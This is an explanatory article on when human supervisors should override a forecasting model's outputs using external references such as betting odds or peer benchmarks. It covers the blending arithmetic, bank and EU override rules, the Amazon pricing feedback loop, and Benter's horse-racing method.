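# When human overseers should override a model's outputs using an external reference signal

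## What it means to correct a model toward an outside reference

People who supervise a forecasting or decision-making system often compare its output with an outside estimate and change the output when the two disagree. For example, a company that publishes win probabilities for basketball games might have a statistical model that gives the home team a 70% chance when betting odds imply 54%. A supervisor has to decide before the game starts which number to publish. The odds may reflect news that the model lacks, such as an injury to a key player. But they may also be wrong, in which case moving toward them would make a good forecast worse.

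An override is a change that a person, or a rule set by people, makes to a model's output before anyone uses it. Examples include a supervisor replacing the model's 70 with 54, and code that keeps the output within ten points of the market. The code counts because a person chose the ten-point limit.

The 54% is a reference signal, meaning an estimate of the same quantity from outside the model. A newspaper column about how tired the home team looks becomes a reference signal only when somebody turns it into a win probability. A peer benchmark is a reference signal made from the judgements of others doing the same task, such as rival firms, colleagues or other models. If a competing website gave the home team a 66% chance of winning, that figure would be a peer benchmark. The outcome is what happens, here a win or a loss, and both the model and the reference are scored against it.

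An override policy sets who may change an output, on what evidence and by how much. Under a replacement policy, the supervisor substitutes the reference's 54% for the model's 70%. Under a blending policy, the supervisor averages the two numbers. Equal weights give 62%, but the best weights depend on how large each estimate's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Under a holding policy, the site publishes nothing for this game until an analyst has checked the injury list. If the analyst finds that the model already had the news, the site publishes the 70% unchanged.

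### From odds to a probability

Bookmakers quote odds, so the supervisor first has to convert them into probabilities. Suppose the decimal odds are 1.80 on the home team and 2.10 on the visitors. Decimal odds are the amount a winning one-dollar bet pays back, including the stake. A bettor who backs the home team breaks even if it wins 1/1.80 of the time, or 55.6%. For the visitors, the figure is 1/2.10, or 47.6%.

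Those two percentages sum to 103.2%. Exactly one team will win, so the true probabilities sum to 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each unrounded percentage by their sum gives market-implied probabilities of 53.8% for the home team and 46.2% for the visitors. The example rounds the home team's probability to 54%.

This division is the most common method. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) point out in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* that it assumes bettors lose the same share of their money on every outcome, about 3.1 cents per dollar in the example. In practice, bettors tend to lose less on likely winners than on unlikely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Simple division ignores this bias, so it makes outsiders look likelier to win than they are.

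Other methods are meant to correct for this. The power method raises each inverse-odds figure to the same power, chosen so that the results sum to 100%. This barely changes the estimate for the game above, which becomes 54.0% instead of 53.8%. The difference is larger for a lopsided game with odds of 1.10 and 7.00, where division gives the outsider 13.6% and the power method gives 10.5%. If a supervisor's model puts that outsider at 10%, the gap is 3.6 points using division and 0.5 points using the power method.

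There is no settled method for converting bookmakers' odds into probabilities. Shin's method treats the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information. Goto and colleagues proved that, on this account, markets with smaller margins should have fewer insiders and therefore less accurate odds, but they found no significant correlation between margin and accuracy. They also found that the power method omits a term needed to fit the data. Their own method, which lowers each outcome's inverse odds by the same number of standard errors, beat the older methods for most of the five bookmakers in a dataset of 90,014 football matches. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) shows that simple division tended to give draws a higher probability than Shin's method did in ten seasons of Spanish league football.

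The odds are still a serious reference. The usual argument for them is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all relevant information because anyone who knew better could profit by betting. Goto and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis in which forecasts from odds outperformed the official FIFA rankings at the Euro 2008 football tournament. However, that result does not show that the market beats a particular model on a particular game.

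### Scoring both numbers against the outcome

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with a win coded as 1 and a loss as 0. If the site gives the home team a 70% chance of winning and it wins, the score for that game is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better; a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

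| What the supervisor does | Published chance | Score if the team wins | Score if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model's output | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Blends with equal weights | 62% | 0.144 | 0.384 |
| Replaces it with the market's figure | 54% | 0.212 | 0.292 |

The result of one game is weak evidence for either keeping the model's 70% or overriding it, because a home win and a home loss are both quite possible whichever number was better. Comparing the two numbers requires many games in which the model gave the home team about a 70% chance and the market gave it about 54%. If home teams win more than 62% of those games, the model's figure has the better average score, and if they win fewer, the market's does.

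The supervisor can only run this comparison if the company has kept the model's original output as well as the published numbers. Without the original output, the company can't tell whether its overrides helped.

### Inherited error

Now suppose that the home team's best player has recovered, and the model's data include the recovery but the market odds do not yet reflect it. A supervisor who replaces the model's 70% with the market's 54% introduces an inherited error, which is a mistake that an override copies from the reference into the output. A reader who sees 54% both on the website and in the odds thinks that two independent forecasters agree, when both numbers come from the market.

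Inherited errors can also be systematic. If a company replaces its forecasts with probabilities derived from betting odds by simple division, it will consistently overstate outsiders' chances in lopsided games, because the odds contain the favourite-longshot bias. Comparing the forecasts with the market would not reveal the error.

Agreement with a reference is different from accuracy. Imagine 100 games in which the market gives the home team a 54% chance each time and home teams win 70. A site that copied the market would have a Brier score of 0.236, while a site that published 70% each time would score 0.210, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Yet the copying site would have a perfect record if sites were judged by their distance from the market. Treating agreement as accuracy is tempting wherever outcomes arrive slowly. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn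 whether a borrower defaults, while a rival's estimate is available today.

Agreement between the model and the reference is weaker support for their estimates when their error correlation is high, meaning they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. If the model's builders trained it on past odds, or if the model and the bookmakers rely on the same faulty injury report, the two estimates will often agree and both be wrong. Agreement is much better support when the estimates come from separate evidence.

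A supervisor also needs to know how much each estimate improves accuracy when the other is already known. A model that merely reproduces the odds adds nothing, but one that is less accurate than the market overall may still add information if it picks up things that bettors miss. So a poor average record alone doesn't justify replacing a model's output every time.

### Overrides in law and bank supervision

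The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

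US bank supervisors took up the subject earlier and in more practical detail. Their central text was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually cited as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The two agencies expected overrides with virtually any model and regarded them as a sign that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended. They asked banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the agencies thought the model probably needs revision. The passage on overrides does not discuss those that consistently make results worse, which would suggest a problem with the override policy.

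The agencies used "benchmarking" to mean comparing a model with vendors' models, credit bureau data or a slower and more accurate pricing model. A discrepancy should lead the bank to investigate, which is closer to holding an output than to replacing it. It does not prove the model wrong, because "the benchmark itself is an alternative prediction" and may differ only in its data or methods. A close match is evidence for the model, but the agencies warned that it could give a bank false comfort.

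Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that adjusts a model should also compare the forecasts of both the original and adjusted versions with what actually happened. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote this test for changes to the model itself, but it also suits overrides if the bank records its figures before and after each one.

It also matters who challenges a model. The agencies observed that users are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage. For example, a trading desk may look hard for a second opinion when a model lowers the value of its position, but accept the figure when the model raises it. Even if each override is defensible, the corrections as a whole would be biased in the desk's favor. The Federal Reserve's cover letter therefore made "effective challenge" a guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

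On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's copy. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

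The new guidance does not use the word "override" and drops the request to track how overrides perform. It mentions benchmarking against other models once, as one way to check a model's design. It allows for "overlays" and adjustments when a model stops performing as expected, and it keeps the comparison of outputs with real outcomes. It also keeps a warning that one fault can affect several models at once if they rely on common assumptions, data or methods. This matters to a bank that uses one model to check another, because the two models' errors may be correlated.

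Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) fall outside the April guidance. The OCC addressed them on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", where every output is held until a person reviews and approves it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in.

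In this framework, how much human control a system needs depends mainly on what could go wrong. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

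## The arithmetic of moving toward a reference

Suppose the basketball site also forecasts the total points in each game, and bookmakers quote a total too. Over a season, the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, is 10 points for the site's model and 8 for the bookmakers. Suppose also that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average.

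A supervisor who published the bookmakers' total every time would cut the typical error from 10 to 8. A weighted average of the two totals can reduce the error further, because in some games the model's total is too high while the bookmakers' is too low, and the two errors partly cancel.

Call the model's typical error a, the reference's typical error b, and their error correlation r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. If the reference gets a weight of w and the model gets the remaining 1 − w, the blend's error in any game is (1 − w) times the model's error plus w times the reference's error. Squaring this and averaging over many games gives the blend's mean squared error:

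(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero finds the lowest point:

w = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

Bates and Granger derived this weight in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) credits their paper with starting the modern literature on combining forecasts. The numerator is the model's squared error minus the part it shares with the reference. The denominator is the average squared difference between the two estimates.

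If the error correlation between the site's model and the bookmakers is 0.3, then rab is 24 and the best weight on the bookmakers is (100 − 24) / (100 + 64 − 48), or 0.66. When the model forecasts 226 points and the bookmakers quote 216, the site should publish about 219. The combined forecast has a typical error of about 7.1 points, lower than either source's alone.

### When moving toward the reference hurts

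Suppose the site covers a second league, where its model typically misses by only 6 points. Bookmakers don't quote totals there, so the supervisor uses a peer benchmark, a rival site's forecast that typically misses by 10. The two sites rely on the same team statistics, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The formula gives (36 − 42) / (36 + 100 − 84), or about −0.12. Moving halfway to the rival's figure would raise the typical error from 6 points to about 7.4.

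The weight is negative because the numerator, a² − rab, is below zero. Moving toward a reference helps only if the error correlation, r, is below a/b, the ratio of the model's typical error to the reference's. For the rival site the ratio is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.7, so even a small step toward the rival makes the forecast worse. If the reference is more accurate than the model, as the bookmakers were, the ratio is above 1 and a small enough step always helps.

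A negative weight on the reference means that the best forecast lies on the far side of the model's forecast from the reference. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang explain in *Too similar to combine?* (2023) that when two forecasts are highly correlated, they tend to miss on the same side, and the less accurate one tends to miss by more. If the rival forecasts 230 points and the model 220, the truth is probably a little below 220. But acting on this would reduce the typical error only from 6 to 5.9 points, and the calculation is sensitive to small mistakes in a, b and r. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which for a supervisor means leaving the model's output unchanged. Radchenko and colleagues found that this often improves accuracy, although zero is rarely the best cutoff.

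Even when a reference deserves some weight, a supervisor can give it too much. Suppose a different rival also misses by 10 points but sends its own scouts to practices, so its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the model's. The best weight on this rival is 0.18.

| Reference | Model's error | Reference's error | Error correlation | Best weight on reference | Error at best weight | Error halfway |
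|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 10 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Rival with the same statistics | 6 | 10 | 0.7 | −0.12 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Rival with its own scouts | 6 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

Because the error curve is symmetric around its lowest point, moving toward the reference improves on the model only up to twice the best weight. For the rival with scouts, any weight between 0 and 0.36 reduces the model's error, and any larger weight makes the error larger. Replacement is a weight of 1, so it beats keeping the model's output only when the best weight is above one half, which happens exactly when the reference is more accurate than the model.

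### Estimating the weight from past cases

A supervisor rarely knows a, b and r, but can estimate the weight from a record of forecasts and outcomes. For each past game, the gap is the reference minus the model's forecast, and the correction is the actual total minus the model's forecast. The weight is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts the correction from the gap.

Three games are far too few for a real estimate but enough to show the calculation. Suppose the gaps were −20, +10 and −10 points, and the corrections needed were −14, +8 and −4. Multiplying each gap by its correction and adding the results gives 400, and the squared gaps add up to 600. The estimated weight is 400/600, or 0.67, so on average the outcome lay two-thirds of the way from the model to the reference. As Wang and colleagues note, this kind of regression gives the same answer as the Bates and Granger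 formula.

If the weight is close to zero, moving toward the reference would not have improved past forecasts. The reference may still be quite accurate, since the model's forecasts may already reflect most of the information in it. If the weight is close to one, the model adds almost nothing once the reference is known, and the supervisor may as well use the reference instead.

*The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (Fair and Shiller, 1988) used a more general version of this test. It regressed actual US output growth on a constant and two forecasts, each with its own coefficient. If both coefficients differ from zero, each forecast contains information the other lacks. If only one does, that forecast already contains whatever is useful in the other. The constant absorbs any steady bias, and the coefficients need not add up to one, so two worthless forecasts can both get zero.

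Fair and Shiller applied the test to forecasts for 1976 to 1986, including those of two commercial firms, Data Resources and Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates. The firms' forecasts were so alike that the regression could not separate them, and Fair and Shiller concluded that the two contained little independent information.

Both firms adjusted their models' forecasts by hand, using whatever else they knew, but forecasts generated mechanically from Fair's economic model still contained substantial information that the adjusted ones lacked. Fair was testing his own model, but he avoided the most obvious source of bias in its favor by using only data from before the period each forecast covered. Without that rule, a model with enough parameters could fit the past perfectly and get a coefficient of one however poor it was. For the same reason, a supervisor should run the regression on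 the outputs the model issued at the time, not on outputs from a version retrained since.

A forecast can get a negative coefficient even if it was the best possible one for its date. Fair and Shiller give the example of a survey taken later in the quarter than a firm's forecast, when news has come out but only a third of the respondents use it. The survey average then moves only a third as far as it should. The regression gives the survey a weight of 3 and the older forecast a weight of −2. Tripling the survey gives the news its full effect, and subtracting twice the older forecast removes the extra copies of everything else.

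#### How far to trust an estimated weight

The main practical difficulty is that estimated weights can be badly wrong when the two sources resemble each other. Suppose a model typically misses by 10 points, a reference by 10.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. The best weight on the reference is 0.02, which nearly ignores it. If the reference typically missed by 9.5 instead, the best weight would be 1.00, which adopts it outright. With 40 past games, the standard error of the estimated weight (its likely distance from the true one) would be about 0.1 for the bookmakers in the table and about 0.5 for this reference. Winkler and Clemen examined this instability in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (1992) as a reason why weights that account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice.

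The regression also works for win probabilities. With outcomes coded 0 or 1, it gives the weight that would have produced the lowest Brier score. Gamblers have estimated such weights for horse races, and researchers have done so for AI forecasters. But luck makes the weight harder to estimate, because a single win or loss is mostly noise when the chances are close to even. If the model and the market typically differ by 8 percentage points, a site needs nearly 4,000 games to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1.

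Forecasters have repeatedly found that a plain average beats weights estimated from data, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, according to Wang and colleagues. *From Many Models, One* (2025) describes a result by Elliott and Liao that, under realistic patterns of error, even the true best weights may gain little over averaging. The table shows something similar for the bookmakers, where equal weights lose only 0.2 points.

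In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), however, fixed equal weights did worse than most of the estimated combinations. Equal weights are also a poor default for a supervisor with one good model and one weak reference, as the table shows for both rivals. A reasonable compromise is to start from a cautious weight and move toward the estimated one as cases accumulate.

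### Why the largest disagreements make the model look bad

Supervisors rarely have time to review every output, so they tend to look at the cases where the model and the reference are furthest apart. Those cases contain a disproportionate share of the model's errors, because a large gap occurs only when the model, the reference, or both have a large error.

If errors are normally distributed, the best weight is also the average share of a gap that comes from the model's error. When the model's total is 20 points above the bookmakers', the model is on average 13 points too high and the bookmakers are 7 points too low. The model's typical error in games with a gap that size is 14.9 points, compared with 10 over the whole season. A supervisor who reviewed only these games would overestimate the model's typical error by about 50%.

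The bookmakers also look less accurate than usual in these games, with a typical error of 9.9 points instead of 8, but a reviewer who treats the reference as the standard will not look for its errors.

This selection affects even a model that is much better than its reference. When the model and the rival site with its own scouts differ by 20 points, the rival's error accounts for about 16 of those points on average and the model's for less than 4. But the model's typical error in those games is 6.8 points, above its usual 6. So a list of model failures drawn from cases where someone noticed a disagreement doesn't show that overrides would help. The supervisor also needs the large-gap cases where the model was right, and a comparison of how far each source was from the outcome.

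### Blending steadily or overriding past a threshold

Many override policies leave the output alone until its gap from the reference passes some limit, and then replace it. This is inefficient when errors are normally distributed. Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, a training lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that with such errors the best weight on an observation does not depend on its value. The output should therefore move the same fraction of the way toward the reference whether the gap is 2 points or 20.

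One possible rule keeps the model's total when it is within 10 points of the bookmakers' total and otherwise switches to the bookmakers' total. If errors are normally distributed, its typical error is 8.4 points, which is worse than steady blending (7.1) or always publishing the bookmakers' total (8). The rule ignores the information in small gaps and moves too far on large ones.

The case for a threshold rests on gross faults, such as software bugs, stale data and typing errors, which produce mistakes far larger than a normal distribution would predict. Suppose a broken feed delivers a bookmakers' total of 22 points instead of 220. A site that gives the bookmakers' total a weight of 0.66 will publish about 90, because the program will average even absurd numbers unless someone has set a limit.

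For decades, weather centers have corrected short-range forecasts toward new instrument readings. Here the forecast is the model and the readings are the reference. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) lists technical faults, human error and transmission problems as sources of gross errors in the readings. ECMWF therefore compares each reading with the forecast before using it. Under the limits described in *On the use of a Huber norm*, an ECMWF technical memorandum, the system typically rejected a surface pressure reading that differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals, or six standard deviations.

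That limit is reasonable on most days. But near the middle of a deep cyclone, the forecast may be wrong by more than 4 hectopascals, so the check can reject a correct reading where forecasters need it most. The centre's newer method relaxes the check and reduces the influence of outlying readings without ignoring them. It did better overall than a method that gave outliers almost no weight, and the centre's summary specifically mentions intense cyclones among the cases that improved.

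A large gap probably means that one source is broken, but it doesn't show which. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a reading is correct. Lorenc, who helped develop the method, explains that it starts with how often readings have been faulty in the past, then updates that figure using first the gap from the forecast and then a comparison with neighboring readings. The same reasoning applies to overrides. If the basketball model's data feed fails in one game in 200, the reference's feed fails in one game in 100, and both kinds of failure cause errors of similar size, then a huge gap is twice as likely to come from the reference as from the model. Replacing the model whenever the gap is huge would be wrong two times out of three.

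A third source can break the tie if its faults are independent of the others'. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing over northern Spain with two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck. These sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wing. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that the flight computer treated the two similar values as correct and discarded the reading from the one sensor that worked. A protection system then pushed the nose down. The German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) states that the crew needed about a minute to stop the descent, during which the aircraft lost roughly 4,000 feet. It landed safely.

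If a site can delay publication, it makes sense to hold any output that crosses the threshold. The typical gap between the basketball model and the bookmakers is 10.8 points. If errors are normally distributed, a gap more than three times that size, about 32 points, would occur in only about one game in 370. The site could blend as usual below 32 points and have an analyst check both feeds above it. If gaps that large appear every week, faults are common enough to be worth fixing at the source.

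### A reference that depends on the output

This arithmetic assumes that the reference stays fixed while the supervisor moves toward it. If the reference also responds to the output, each correction changes the next one.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, April 2011) describes what happened when a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Both prices rose the next day, and Eisen began to track them.

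Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each rule makes some sense alone. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and that it charged enough extra to buy one from profnath if an order came in.

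The two rules multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. Because this is greater than one, the price grew by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), long enough for ten daily rounds. Ten rounds starting from $2,198,177.95 give about $23.7 million, close to the actual peak of $23,698,655.93.

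The starting price hardly matters. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have kept the price rising for as long as the loop ran. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the product of their multipliers would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 200 rounds. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions the fly book together with a case of prices falling too low, in which software that tracked competitors priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small vendors up to £100,000.

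On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The drop did not fix the problem. Anderson (2011) noted at the time, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April.

A price cap would have stopped the climb only at the cap, but giving some weight to an independent estimate would have prevented it. Suppose bordeebook had valued the book at $50, perhaps by looking at the used copies, and had set its price halfway between $50 and the price given by its usual markup over profnath. Each round would then have multiplied the old price by 0.634 and added $25. The price would have settled at about $68 from any starting point, including $23 million.

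## A horse-racing model combined with the public's odds

In 1985, William Benter, an American who had made his living counting cards at blackjack, began using a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races. His operations have probably made close to a billion dollars, part of which went to partners, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018). He thought his most important innovation was a rule that corrected the model's estimates using the odds at the track.

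The public's odds are set by other bettors. In Hong Kong all the bets go into a pool, the Jockey Club keeps about 17%, and the winners share the rest. If the public has put 20% of the money on a horse, its market-implied probability is 20%, and a winning one-dollar bet pays 0.83/0.20, or $4.15. Everyone in the pool is trying to pick the same winner, so the odds are a peer benchmark as well as a price. The result is known within minutes.

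Benter's first partner, Alan Woods, was a former actuary who had studied the Hong Kong tracks for a year. When the early program produced bizarre predictions, Woods changed them by hand. By the summer of 1986 the two had lost $120,000 of their $150,000. The loss does not show whether Woods's changes helped, because the partners might have lost even more by betting on the model's original predictions.

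The partners split up, and Benter returned in 1988 with a better model. He recalls winning $600,000 in his first year back and losing a little in the next. He then began using the model to refine the public odds, and won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season. He was also improving the model and betting more in those years, so the increase can't be attributed to the odds alone.

### How the two estimates are combined

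Benter's *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008; first published in 1994) describes a two-step method that uses the public's odds only in the second step.

The first step is to build a fundamental model, which uses facts about the race and ignores the betting. Benter took the idea from Bolton and Chapman's 1986 paper *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, which fitted such a model to 200 races. Each horse gets a score, a weighted sum of variables such as its past speed, the weight it carries and its jockey's record. Its chance of winning is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the runners' scores. A horse whose score is 0.7 higher than a rival's is about twice as likely to win.

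The second step combines that chance with the market's:

combined chance ∝ (market probability)^α × (model probability)^γ

The program calculates this product for every horse and divides each product by the total, so that the chances in a race add up to 100%. Benter estimated the exponents α and γ from past races, choosing the values that gave the actual winners the highest probability. He used races that the fundamental model had not been trained on, because reusing its training races would have given the model too large an exponent.

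Suppose α is 0.6 and γ is 0.4 in a race with three runners. The last two columns show the average return on a one-dollar bet, after the Jockey Club takes its 17%, if the model's chance or the combined chance were correct.

| Horse | Market | Model | Combined | Return per $1, model | Return per $1, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 24% | $1.25 | $0.98 |
| B | 50% | 45% | 48% | $0.75 | $0.80 |
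| C | 30% | 25% | 28% | $0.69 | $0.78 |

Horse A is an excellent bet by the model's figures, but by the combined figures a bet on it loses about two cents per dollar on average, and the program would not bet on this race. A gambler needs this correction more than most users of a forecast, because a gambler bets only when the model gives a horse a better chance than the market does, and the model is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree widely.

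In this race the formula gives almost the same answer as a weighted average of the percentages, but the two methods differ more for outsiders. If the market gives one of two horses a 1% chance and the model gives it 10%, averaging with these weights produces 4.6%, while the formula produces 2.6%. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a very low probability from one source pulls the result down more than it would in an average.

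The exponents don't have to add up to one. A total above one pushes the combined chances toward the extremes, and a total below one pulls them closer together. If γ is zero, the model adds nothing to the odds.

### Why Benter trusted the odds

Some people at a racetrack know things that no model's data include, such as whether a trainer means to win today, and their bets move the odds. *Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models* (Sung and Johnson, 2007) describes one way this happens. A jockey whose horse has no hope of finishing in the first three has little reason to push it, and there may even be a reason to hold it back, because a poor finish conceals the horse's ability and lets its owner and trainer profit by betting on it next time. A model trained on results would then lower its estimate of the horse's chances, while the owner's and trainer's bets would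 shorten the horse's odds.

Benter also had statistical grounds for correcting his fundamental model's probabilities. When he grouped horses by their odds, those probabilities consistently differed from how often the horses won.

The correction blended the model's estimates with the public's odds by a fixed rule. It applied the same two exponents to every horse in every race, whether the model and the public differed by one point or twenty. Nobody had to decide whether to trust the odds more on a particular evening, as Woods had done with the model's output, and nobody could remember only the corrections that worked. Bettors can also test a fixed rule on past races before risking money on it.

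People still contributed their knowledge, but earlier in the process. Bob Moore, a New Zealander who worked among the Hong Kong betting teams, watched films of old races to find horses that would have won if others had not bumped or blocked them. Bloomberg Businessweek describes this as a kind of adjustment for bad luck that made the algorithms more effective. Knowledge in this form can be added to the model as another variable, with a weight estimated from past results.

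Benter's model had made money without the public's odds, but he claimed that adding them made betting dramatically more profitable. Chapman (2008), in *Still Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, also reports clear evidence of positive returns over 2,000 Hong Kong races from a 20-variable model that did not use the odds.

### A test at Wolverhampton

Sung and Johnson tested Benter's procedure on 1,675 flat races at Wolverhampton, an English track, between January 1995 and August 2000. To make the test hard, they took their ten fundamental variables from Bolton and Chapman's paper, so bettors had had years to learn about them.

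Sung and Johnson compared two ways of using the odds. The one-step version put the odds and all ten variables into a single model, fitted to 1,110 races. The two-step version used 555 of those races to fit the fundamental model and the other 555 to fit the exponents. They then simulated bets with each version on the remaining 565 races, using the Kelly rule, which stakes more when the estimated advantage is larger. They reset the bankroll after each bet so that a lucky win could not inflate later stakes.

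The one-step model returned 0.96% and the two-step model 17.53%. Sung and Johnson attribute the difference to overlap between the odds and the ten variables, which makes it hard to estimate each input's separate effect in a single model. In the one-step model, a faster previous race slightly lowered a horse's estimated chance, although that coefficient was too imprecise to mean much. The two-step method first fits the ten variables without the odds, then weights them as a group alongside the odds.

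The fitted exponents were about 0.78 for the public's figures and 0.14 for the model's. For the three horses in the table, these exponents give chances of 22%, 48% and 30%, close to the public's figures.

The fundamental model was clearly worse than the market, but it probably added a little information that the odds lacked. One measure of fit runs from 0% for a forecaster who gives every runner the same chance to 100% for one who always gives the winner a 100% chance. On the races used to fit the exponents, the scores calculated from Sung and Johnson's results are 12.7% for the odds alone and 12.9% for the combination. The fundamental model alone scored 9.6% on the earlier races. If the model added nothing, a gain of 0.2 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

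The variables that stayed important once the odds were added suggest what information the odds missed. Jockeys' records mattered in the fundamental model but lost most of their importance when the odds were included, presumably because bettors already pay attention to jockeys. A horse's average speed over its last four races, which bettors have to calculate for themselves, stayed important. But its position in the starting stalls did too, and that is usually public the day before, so the difficulty of finding or calculating information is not the whole explanation.

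The 17.53% return is weaker evidence than the measure of fit. It comes from one simulation at one track, with no margin of error given, and a few winners at long odds can change such a figure greatly. The simulation also used the final odds to choose its bets, which a real bettor does not know in time.

### Odds that arrive too late

In a betting pool, the odds keep changing until the race starts, and the track may still be adding up the last bets while the horses are running. Benter therefore used the odds displayed a minute or two before the start. The fundamental model can run hours earlier, so only the step that combines its output with the public's odds has to wait until the last moments.

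Sung and Johnson argue that this makes the two-step method the only practical one, because a one-step model would take too long to run. Their claim seems too strong. A fitted one-step model's score is also the sum of a part that depends on the odds and a part that does not, and a bettor can calculate the second part in advance.

The larger difficulty is that late bets can change the reference itself. The magazine Canadian Thoroughbred reports that betting pools jump by 200–300% in the final two minutes of betting. In July 2025, the horse Nanci Griffith stood at 18-1 as the gate opened at Del Mar in California and fell to 6-1 by the finish. *How algorithms are changing horse betting and outraging gamblers in the process*, a 2026 Yahoo Sports article, attributes the drop to a massive bet just before the start. If the track kept 15% of the pool, the horse's market-implied probability rose from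 about 4.5% to 11.5%. With Sung and Johnson's exponents, that change alone would roughly double the combined chance. It would also cut the payout by more than half.

A bettor should therefore fit the exponents to odds recorded at the same point before the race as the odds the program will use. Exponents fitted to final odds give too much weight to early odds, which don't yet reflect the information in later bets.

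### Computer bettors in the pool

When Benter began, the odds came almost entirely from people's opinions. That is no longer true at many American tracks, where about two dozen large syndicates now bet using algorithms. Industry experts told Yahoo Sports that these syndicates account for 30% to 40% of the money bet at certain tracks. Roeder (2023), in *Winning Edge*, found that the members of one betting platform increased their share of the money bet on California racing from 3% to 30% in 15 years.

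Computer bettors' share of late money can depend heavily on the rules, as it does in New York. In 2021, the New York Racing Association (NYRA) barred them from the last minutes of betting on winners. They could still bet late in other pools, and Thoroughbred Daily News' *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* reports that their share of last-minute money in several of those pools had grown significantly since 2022. In *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*, McKenna (2026) announced for the association that, from 5 February 2026, they would also have to stop betting at one minute to post in the remaining pools.

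Their share of all NYRA betting then fell from 20–22% to 12–13%, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026). At the Belmont Stakes festival it was 11%, down from 20.2% a year earlier, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026). NYRA's measure of late odds changes in exacta pools, where bettors pick the first two horses in order, fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 after the change. For a syndicate, though, the cut-off makes the reference less complete, because ordinary bettors can move the odds for about three more minutes after its program has to stop.

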